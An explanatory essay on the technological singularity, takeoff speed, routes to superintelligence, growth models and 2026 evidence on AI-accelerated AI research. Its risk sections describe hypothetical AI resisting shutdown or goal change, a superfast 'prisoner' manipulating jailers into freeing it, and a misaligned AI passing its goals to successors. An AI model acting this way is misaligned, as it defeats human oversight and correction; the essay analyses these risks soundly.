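# Takeoff speed, uploads and human-machine merger: how the route to a singularity changes the risk

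## The singularity, the routes to it and the standard risk argument

A technological singularity is a point at which intelligence far above the human level transforms the world. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over whether it will happen, how quickly it would unfold and whether people would survive it. Artificial intelligence is the best-known route. Other proposed routes involve copying a human brain into software, connecting it to a machine, or improving it through genetics or medicine.

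Much of the worry about a singularity comes from expecting that the change will be very fast and that the new minds will not share human values. These expectations developed in arguments about AI, and it is less settled how far they hold for minds that start out as people.

### Three senses of the word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by growing without limit. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology that changed ever faster and seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge used the term in 1983, and other writers have since used it to mean rather different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, sorted these meanings into three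 schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007).

One school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, uses "singularity" to mean accelerating technological change. On this view, technology helps to produce more technology, so the pace of change rises, and people tend to underestimate it because they expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Proponents of the strong form of the thesis also claim that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict when a given invention will arrive. Kurzweil made this kind of forecast in 2005, when he predicted human-level AI by 2030.

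In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) describes the singularity as a point past which prediction fails, because our models of the world no longer apply once minds greater than ours drive events. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form of this claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where it would move, you would have to play as well as it did. Vinge thought that science fiction writers had felt the difficulty first. They could once set the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their careful extrapolations ran into it within decades. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

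The remaining sense is the intelligence explosion, a chain of improvements in which each more intelligent system helps to make the next. The idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. In Yudkowsky's strong version, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), treats Good's mechanism as the core meaning of "singularity". He leaves open whether the growth would also be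 a finite-time singularity, meaning that its curve would rise past every limit before a definite date.

Yudkowsky points out that the modest versions of the three ideas support one another, while the strong versions contradict one another. For example, extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099 means forecasting what nobody can forecast, according to the horizon thesis. It also means assuming that progress keeps its old pace after much faster designers have taken over. None of the modest versions specifies how long the transition to superhuman intelligence would last, which the literature discusses separately as takeoff speed.

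### Two measures of takeoff speed

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level intelligence to intelligence far above it. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures its speed by the time between a machine reaching general human-level intelligence and one becoming superintelligent. By superintelligent, he means greatly outperforming people in nearly every field that matters. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group's notes on the book, gives his three classes: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom also describes a crossover, after which the system improves mainly through its own work rather than the work of others. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one.

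Both ends of this measurement are hard to define. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI of human level) and "superintelligence" are vague terms, and that one can hardly say how "super" an intelligence is without saying what it can do in the world. She would rather ask how many years of progress in batteries, materials or spacecraft, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring if AI could do all the intellectual work of today's scientists and engineers.

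The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, had already proposed an outward measure of this kind, the total output of the world economy. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles within a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. At growth of 3 per cent a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 per cent. The test is therefore whether the economy passes through a stage of very rapid but still intermediate growth. In the fast takeoff that Christiano argues against, growth jumps from 3 per cent to 3,000 per cent without passing through intermediate rates such as 30 per cent.

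For the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo searched historical estimates of world output for a similar leap, looking for any period in which output doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier in four times as many. He found two. Output doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, with no earlier doubling on record within 24,000 years. It doubled again between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. Data for such remote periods are sparse, so these are weak precedents, and he found none since.

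Whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast can depend on whether it is measured by time or by economic output. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but makes up so small a part of the economy that total output hardly changes until the systems are nearly transformative. The technology develops slowly, but the takeoff may be fast by Christiano's test. In a written debate with Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky raised a more radical objection. He expected regulation and institutional delay to keep AI from affecting output much at all, so that growth would stay near 5 per cent a year until a superintelligence killed everyone.

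"Slow" is also a misleading word for the takeoff Christiano describes. His slow takeoff could be over within a decade, and it would disrupt the world earlier than a fast one would, because weaker systems would transform the economy before the strongest ones exist. The time left to react is what matters for risk. A takeoff is fast if it takes days or months, which leaves very little time to react, and slow if it lasts many years.

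### Four routes

Vinge listed several ways to superhuman intelligence in 1993, and Bostrom's book has five: AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks or organisations. The last improves the way many minds work together, while each of the other four changes a particular kind of mind. Those four differ in what can be improved and who can improve it.

An autonomous AI is an AI system that pursues goals by itself and is not part of any person's mind. At first, human researchers improve its program and the hardware that runs it, and AI systems take over more of this work as they become able to. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates three feedback loops. AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and automate chip production. The software loop has the shortest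 delay, the time it takes to train a new model, and people will probably automate it first. Chip production has the longest, because someone has to build new factories. If better software alone can't sustain an explosion, adding better chip designs might be enough, and if not, all three loops together might be.

An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* divides the job into three steps: scan a brain in great detail, translate the scans into a working model, and run the model on a sufficiently powerful computer. Bostrom thought incremental progress could deliver all three technologies by very roughly the middle of this century. A map of the connections between neurons, with a simple model of each neuron, may be detailed enough, but the physicist Richard Jones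 argues that a simulation would have to include the molecules, and that this makes the project infeasible. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes an alternative in which artificial parts gradually replace the brain's own. Less exact copying could yield a partial emulation, which is software that reproduces some of the brain's useful mechanisms without reproducing a person.

Chalmers observes that even a perfect upload is only as intelligent as the original. Any gains have to come from faster hardware, many copies working together, or changes to the emulated brain. Engineers or the uploads themselves could make these improvements. Vinge distinguishes thinking that is only faster, which he calls weak superhumanity, from thinking that is better, and doubts that a thousand years of a dog's thoughts, run at high speed, would produce one human insight.

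Merger means joining a person and an AI so closely that they think or act as one system. The usual proposal relies on a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Engineers improve the interface and the AI, while the brain stays much as it was. Yudkowsky supposes that people with such devices would use their added intelligence to design the next generation of devices, creating a feedback loop. Vinge thought this route was easier than pure AI because human evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He suggested starting modestly, with teams of people and computers at chess tournaments and with implants for stroke patients, who would benefit greatly from even 100 bits per second. Bostrom is much more doubtful. According to *SRG 4*, the next instalment of the notes, he cites the health risks of implants, the difficulty of outdoing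 the eyes and other existing channels, and the likelihood that the brain's real bottlenecks lie elsewhere. He also doesn't expect people to download knowledge from one another, since each brain represents concepts in its own way.

Intelligence amplification means making people more intelligent by genetic, medical or electronic means. Vinge used the phrase mainly for networks and interfaces, but biological enhancement is a separate route. Scientists improve the human brain, and may in time be enhanced people themselves. Better nutrition brings modest gains, and drugs may bring some. Bostrom expects far more from genetics. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would choose among embryos by their genes, grow new eggs and sperm from the cells of the best, and repeat the cycle, so that many rounds of selection fit into a single human generation. Another technique would remove the small harmful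 mutations that every genome carries. Bostrom thinks such methods might produce a population whose average member is more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. In the discussion under *SRG 4*, one participant replaced "machine" with "person" in Good's argument and asked whether it still worked. It does formally, but the children have to grow up before they can improve anything, so the generation time, the length of one round of the improvement loop, is far longer than for software. Chalmers suspects that any enhancement that keeps a biological core would be at best the first stage of an explosion.

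### The standard risk argument

Good added a condition to his prediction. The ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge thought that it would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. Later writers turned this unease into an argument, which usually has autonomous AI as its subject and which comes down to four premises:

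1. Capability: people can build systems far more intelligent than themselves.
2. Speed: such systems may arrive too fast for people to correct their errors.
3. Values: intelligence does not guarantee good goals.
4. Power: most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and to resist correction.

If all four hold, advanced AI could end human control over the future. Alignment is the attempt to prevent this by getting a powerful system to pursue what its makers, or people in general, want. Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be a clearly safer path, but after going through his proposals for it, he admitted that he could not be sure it was.

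Vinge illustrates capability with a prisoner locked in a house, with limited contact with the outside, who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. Each second of the jailers' time gives the prisoner more than eleven days to plan. Vinge argues that the prisoner would eventually offer helpful advice that happened to lead to freedom. This prisoner is only faster than the jailers, whereas Chalmers reserves the word superintelligence for a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

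The speed premise matters because people usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and then repairing it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an intelligence explosion would leave no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error, because institutions work on a much longer timescale. For example, a legislature that needs three years to pass a law cannot respond in time to a six-month takeoff.

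The values premise rests on the idea that how well a system pursues a goal is separate from which goal it pursues, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. A chess program is a small-scale example. It searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. If a programmer reverses the sign of the scores, the same search will look just as skillfully for the quickest way to lose.

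The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with quite different final goals would tend to share some intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and staying in existence. For example, a system whose only goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible would have a use for every computer it could get. It would also compute fewer digits if someone switched it off or changed its goal, so it would have a reason to prevent both.

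## Whether a singularity requires a fast takeoff

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion includes no timescale. If each machine can design a better one, the chain continues whether a design takes an afternoon or thirty years. The claim that takeoff would be fast therefore needs a separate argument. If takeoff is slow, superintelligence might still arrive, but people would have time to correct some of their mistakes along the way.

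### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into an argument with explicit premises. He writes AI for an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ for one more intelligent than any person, and AI++ for a superintelligence. The premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

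The premises imply that there will be AI++ before too long. Each holds only if there are no defeaters, Chalmers's term for circumstances or motives that keep intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. A nuclear war or a successful ban on research would be a defeater.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He chose these figures to be cautious, and thinks "within years" would also be reasonable for the steps beyond AI. His argument is still compatible with a slow takeoff, because it allows decades for each of those steps.

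The step from AI to AI+ relies on engineers usually being able to improve a program or a learning method once it works. Chalmers needs a proportionality thesis for the step to AI++, namely that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a system 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that system builds one 10 per cent more intelligent again, and so on. After 49 rounds, the latest system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first. This takes less than a year if each round lasts a week, but almost a century if each round lasts two years.

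Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious threat to the thesis. In his example, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a gain of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even infinitely many rounds would raise intelligence by only about 21 per cent in total.

Chalmers also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines design faster processors, run on them, and so finish the next design sooner. Either could happen without the other. Minds of fixed intelligence could think faster and faster, or each generation of machines could be more intelligent than the last but take just as long to produce its successor. In the second case, the intelligence explosion might be slow enough to last for human generations.

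### The growth equation

Many mathematical models of the explosion use a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the ability of the AI systems, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, k is a constant that sets the pace, and r measures how strongly ability feeds back into further improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026) describes what happens for different values of r. When r is 0, ability has no effect on the rate of improvement, and A rises in a straight line. When r is between 0 and 1, A rises ever faster, but its percentage growth falls. When r is exactly 1, percentage growth stays constant, so growth is exponential. When r is above 1, percentage growth rises along with A, and the curve becomes vertical at a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity.

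Suppose that A starts at 1 and grows by 2 per cent a year at first. After fifty years, A is 2.25 if r is one half and about 2.7 if r is 1. If r is 2, A = 50/(50 − t), where t is the number of years since the start. A then doubles after 25 years, again after another 12.5, and again after another 6.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before it, so infinitely many fit into fifty years, and A grows without limit as t approaches 50.

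Let A stand for world output. It doubles from 6.25 to 12.5 between years 42 and 46, and first doubles within a single year between years 48 and 49, from 25 to 50. The four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling begins, and an eight-year doubling (years 34 to 42) likewise comes before the first two-year doubling (years 46 to 48). This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, and it still ends in a singularity in the strict mathematical sense.

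The exponent r determines the shape of the curve, but the curve can take almost any length of time to become vertical. With r at 1.1 and the same initial growth, it takes 500 years. In Bostrom's model, by contrast, the effort available for improvement rises in proportion to intelligence, and each further gain becomes easier in the same proportion, so r is again 2. Thorstad (2024) notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that intelligence in this model grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

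The length of the takeoff also depends on where human level falls on the curve. If A measures ability and the systems reach human level in year 0 of the fifty-year example, they take 49.5 years to become a hundred times as able. If they reach human level only in year 49, when A is 50, the next hundredfold increase takes less than a year. A takeoff that is quite short by Bostrom's measure can therefore follow decades of gradual progress.

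### Improvement in rounds

The equation assumes continuous improvement, in which a system gets slightly better at research at every instant and can use the gain at once. In practice, people or machines have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that a finite-time singularity depends far more on the length of these rounds, called the generation time, than on the size of each improvement.

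The central result is a theorem with two conditions. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds, and let each round add some amount to A. There is a finite-time singularity if and only if both of these hold:

- The Zeno condition: the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time.
- The boundlessness condition: the amounts added to A add up past every limit.

If the lengths of the rounds do not add up to a finite time, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, and finitely many finite gains cannot make A infinite. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a ceiling however many rounds there are. If the total time is finite and the total gain is infinite, infinitely many rounds finish by a definite date, and A exceeds every level before that date.

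An example from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) meets both. In it, AIs take over the work of doubling computer speeds, and the first doubling takes them two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doubling times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ...) add up to four years, by which time speed has passed every limit.

The Zeno condition can fail even if rounds keep getting shorter and their length approaches zero. If the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, a million rounds take about 14 years and a billion take about 21. The total keeps rising without limit, so there is no singularity, however large the gain in each round. If the rounds shorten slightly faster, so that the nth takes 1/n^1.01 years, there is a singularity even when the nth round adds just 1/n to A. Chalmers's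 series of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent violates the boundlessness condition instead, so it cannot produce a singularity however short the generations become.

The fifty-year example changes if no round can take less than a year. One way to rerun it is to make every round last exactly one year and add 0.02A², the amount A would rise in a year if it kept growing at the rate it had when the round began. Another is to treat each doubling in the original example as one round. The doublings still take 25 years, then 12.5 years and so on, but any that would have taken less than a year now takes exactly one year.

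| Year | Continuous growth | One-year rounds, each adding 0.02A² | Doubling rounds that shorten to one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 45 | 10 | 7.2 | 8 |
| 49 | 50 | 14 | 32 |
| 50 | vertical | 18 | 64 |
| 55 | – | 575 | 2,048 |
| 57 | – | about 1 million | 8,192 |

Neither version has a singularity at year 50 or later. When each round adds 0.02A², growth becomes doubly exponential, and once A is large, its number of digits roughly doubles every year. A passes 20 billion in year 58. When each round doubles A, growth settles into an ordinary exponential with one doubling a year. The lack of a vertical asymptote is therefore not reassuring in itself, since in both versions A is far above its starting level within a decade of year 50.

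*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers a course like that of the doubling rounds quite plausible. An agent can complete a round of improvement in seconds by rewriting the instructions and tools around it, but such gains would probably run out quickly without changes to the underlying model. Better methods of pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, take months, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making equipment might take decades. The time each round takes could fall considerably as machines take over the work, but probably not to zero.

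AI progress will likely have four phases. At first, people do the research, and AI ability grows exponentially at their pace. As AI takes over the research, each round of improvement takes less time and growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get much shorter, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, growth levels off because the systems run into limits of hardware, training data, algorithms or intelligence itself.

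Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar limit with a different model. He calculates the factor by which a small gain in research ability multiplies from one development cycle to the next, after allowing for the rising difficulty of further progress. If the factor is above one, gains amplify themselves. But if the factor is two and a cycle takes a year, an extra gain can at most double each year, however much effort goes into the research. Burtsev also points out that rapid progress is not evidence of self-amplification, because large budgets can also produce it, and that a self-amplifying process can begin too slowly for anyone to notice.

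For the same reason, nobody could confirm a finite-time singularity from a period of rising growth rates. If a measure of ability, A, grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after that, and the pattern continued, A would grow faster than exponentially but remain finite at every date.

### Thorstad's critique and the replies

These models describe what follows if the feedback is strong enough. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that it would stay strong for long. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He objects to the assumption that AI's intelligence would grow from there at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence.

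Past acceleration isn't enough to show that a singularity is coming, because growth often slows. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the history of world population, and their curve reached infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad's other objections concern what might slow the growth of intelligence. Good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and only huge increases in labour and money kept Moore's law going. Bottlenecks could also slow growth. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Physical constraints, such as the heat chips produce and the size of atoms,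 could have a similar effect. He also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance.

Thorstad also thinks Chalmers gives too little evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers observes that Alan Turing was only relatively slightly better at design than an average person, yet this difference let him invent a computer when the average person would have invented nothing important. He replies that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. It also concerns design ability, which is not the same as intelligence, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have done his work.

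Thorstad is right that the Turing example is not evidence about the fiftieth round of improvement. His point about ideas is less decisive. One commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an online digest of his paper, replies that progress can accelerate even though each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty.

Suppose, in a standard model from growth economics, that AI systems do the research, that their number rises in proportion to the efficiency of their software, and that the stock of computers stays fixed. The exponent in the growth equation is then r = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2, so the continuous model has a singularity even though ideas become harder to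 find.

The bottleneck objection is harder to answer. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better software could make AI more capable very quickly because it needs no new factories. However, researchers still need computers to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that if research labour and computing power cannot substitute for each other well enough, extra AI researchers will wait for experiments and the explosion will die out. Its attempt to estimate how well they substitute, using companies' spending, was inconclusive.

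Even with plenty of computers, researchers may get in one another's way. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, observes that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to follow others. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide the work, avoid repeating it and combine the results. If the technology for coordinating them improves as fast as their number grows, the usual prediction of an explosion holds. If it improves more slowly, the explosion may take longer, or automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Economists have hardly studied which of these outcomes is likely.

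The comparison between computing power and performance depends on the scale used for performance. Chess ratings use the logarithmic Elo scale, so a linear rise in rating corresponds to an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Thorstad asked for a plausible measure on which performance grows exponentially, and one candidate is the length of task that an AI system can complete reliably. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that this length has grown at least exponentially in recent years. But the measure is narrow, because a system that never failed at one kind of task would have an infinite score and might still lack other abilities.

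On the burden of proof, the commenter cites studies in which the world economy has followed a hyperbola over the long run, which would make continued acceleration the default expectation. Population also followed such a curve until it stopped doing so, which supports Thorstad's caution. Another participant asks why the growth has to be sustained when a few days of it might be enough. The reply is that a short burst would be impressive but not a break in history, much like population growth since 1800. That standard seems too demanding for assessing risk, because growth only has to continue until the systems are well beyond human control, even if it flattens afterwards.

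*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to test the feedback with current data. It estimates that for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, after models had gained 16 points since early 2025. That is a compounded gain of about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold.

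This is below the threshold, and the engineers' own estimate is probably too high. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the effect was rising, so the most recent points may be worth more. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, but they warn that it might at first be confined to work that computers can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. Thorstad's objections therefore do not rule out an explosion, but they give good reason to doubt that it would continue smoothly through many orders of magnitude.

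### The answer for each sense of "singularity"

A singularity in Kurzweil's sense does not require a fast takeoff, since technological change can accelerate along a smooth exponential for a century.

Vinge's limit on prediction depends on how far the new minds surpass ours. Taking forty years to develop a superintelligence would not in itself make its actions foreseeable. But a slow takeoff does give people more time to study weaker systems and influence later ones, which may let them predict some of the outcome in general terms.

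An intelligence explosion requires only that the improvements add up to intelligence far above the human level, whether each round of improvement takes a day or twenty years. Even in Yudkowsky's strong version, where the number of improvements grows with each round, the speed in calendar time depends on how long a round takes.

Only a finite-time singularity requires extreme speed, and only at the end. The rounds must shorten towards zero, so the last stretch would be faster than any takeoff Bostrom describes. The decades before it can be slow, as in the fifty-year example. If rounds have a minimum length, this kind of singularity cannot happen, but the other kinds remain possible. A slow takeoff can therefore lead to a singularity in the broad sense that matters for risk, a world transformed by superintelligence.

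### Whether a slow takeoff would be safer

A slow takeoff would be safer in several ways. If AI improves in small steps, a flaw that would be disastrous in a superintelligence may first appear in a system that people can still switch off. Workers would have more time to change jobs, and institutions would have more time to write and enforce rules. Cunningham and colleagues say that rapid acceleration would make these adjustments harder.

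A slower takeoff also makes it less likely that one project will gain control of everything. In Bostrom's version of the risk argument, the leader pulls so far ahead that nobody can resist it. Thorstad points out that a slower rise gives competitors more time to contest the leader's power. He adds that anyone who stops assuming explosive growth must explain how less powerful systems could destroy humanity or permanently limit its future. Hacking, fraud and even stolen weapons might not be enough.

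Thorstad also suggests that people could leave more of the safety work to later generations, but this follows only if the danger is distant. A slow takeoff can still begin soon, and AI systems already contribute to the research that produces their successors.

How much time people gain depends on when dangerous abilities appear. If the legislature that needs three years to pass a law starts in year 10 of the fifty-year example, A rises by 8 per cent before the law is ready, but if it starts in year 46, A quadruples. Gaps between rivals widen in the same way. A project two years behind the leader has about 91 per cent of the leader's ability in year 30, half of it in year 48 and only a fifth six months before the end. A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test can thus recreate the dangers of a fast one in its last few years, and people would have to use the earlier decades to prepare.

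Some dangers do not require acceleration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* ends with the case in which AI makes its own development ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, so that each year brings a decade of progress at the old pace. The same legislature would then face thirty years of such progress before its law took effect, and a company three months ahead of its rival would have a lead equivalent to two and a half years. Much of this might not matter if safety research and public deliberation also went ten times faster, but there is no reason to expect them to keep up.

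A flaw in one system could also spread to its successors. A misaligned AI that helps build the next generation could deliberately pass on its goals, and its successor could do the same. Longer rounds of development give people more time to inspect each system, but they still have to find the flaw. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), records a worry that automated AI research could leave people less able to understand and control the systems it produces. Some observers, however, see such automation as just an extension of ordinary software tools. If people stop understanding their systems early on, extra years will not help much.

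Control could also pass to machines gradually. Suppose companies and governments hand decisions to AI systems in one area after another because the systems do the work better and more cheaply. After thirty years, people might depend on them too heavily to take the decisions back, even though no single year had looked like a takeoff. The values and power premises could hold throughout, since neither is about speed. People would have many more chances to change course than in a sudden takeover, but they would need to recognise the problem and accept the disadvantages of acting on it, perhaps while their competitors did not. Anyone who argues for this scenario also has to meet Thorstad's demand for detail and explain why people could not reverse the process once its effects became clear.

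## How fast AI, implants and genetic enhancement could improve themselves

A round of improvement ends only when its result can help with the next one. New AI software may reach that point within days, whereas a child with an improved genome needs about twenty years. The table gives rough figures for each route except uploading.

| Route | What one round consists of | Rough length | Main limits |
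|---|---|---|---|
| AI, through software and training | An idea, code, experiments and often a newly trained model | Days to months | Computing power, human judgement |
| AI, through chips | A new chip design and sometimes a new factory | One to several years | Manufacturing and construction |
| Merger | A new device, safety trials, surgery and practice | Several years | Medicine, and the pace of the brain |
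| Genetic enhancement | Choosing or editing a genome, then raising a child | About twenty years | Childhood |

### Software, training and chips

AI companies usually follow the same steps to improve their models. A researcher has an idea, such as a new way for a model to learn from its mistakes, writes the code and tries it on a small model. If the idea also works in larger experiments, it goes into the next training run. Once trained and tested, the new model can help with the research. AI has contributed to individual steps for years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions a 2016 system that found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, and a 2022 system that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a network's computation.

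An AI agent may write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still takes time to run. Pretraining takes months, but the later stages of training are shorter, so a company can repeat them several times on one pretrained model.

The chip loop is slower because even a finished design takes months to manufacture. But better chips speed up every experiment and training run in the software loop.

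### The evidence from 2026

The fullest attempt to measure the software loop is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and studied the company's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the truth was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

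On the main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models, and not its unreleased ones, could still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace.

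Even a true doubling would not show that an intelligence explosion had begun. METR's headline figure compares the average pace of two periods, so it shows how much the pace changed between them but not whether it is still rising. In the growth equation, a one-off increase in k and an exponent above 1 could look much the same for a year.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and stresses how uncertain this is. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power that goes into training the models, was not the cause. But researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. The model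 Tadepalli uses makes the pace of software progress proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With compute fixed, labour has to rise about 3.5-fold to double the pace. If compute grows too, doubling both is enough, and labour then accounts for only about half of the gain. On this view, AI may still have started the acceleration, but sustaining it would depend on how quickly Anthropic can get more chips.

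Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls in October, saying the latest model let them work up to twelve times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought and partly because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company equally.

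An earlier analysis, published in July by METR (2026), shows how large that difference can be. It starts from an eightfold increase in the code that researchers produced. If coding and the rest of research are strong complements, so that more of one is of little use without more of the other, AI must have made coding at least 23 times faster. Researchers then spend only about a third as much time coding as before, and the other work limits their productivity to 2.75 times its previous level. If the two kinds of work can easily replace each other, a 4.2-fold increase in coding speed is enough to explain the extra code, because researchers nearly double the time they spend coding.

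Outsiders cannot check much of METR's November assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The benchmark index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. However, METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, though it changed its mind about this several times during its review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also says it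 is plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

OpenAI published its own figures on 18 November. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that between March and October the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on those that take four to eight. Part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. On their own, the agents handled 79 per cent of the assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25 per cent of those to write code for running models. The pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September. By November, some of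 them described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant, and one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage for long.

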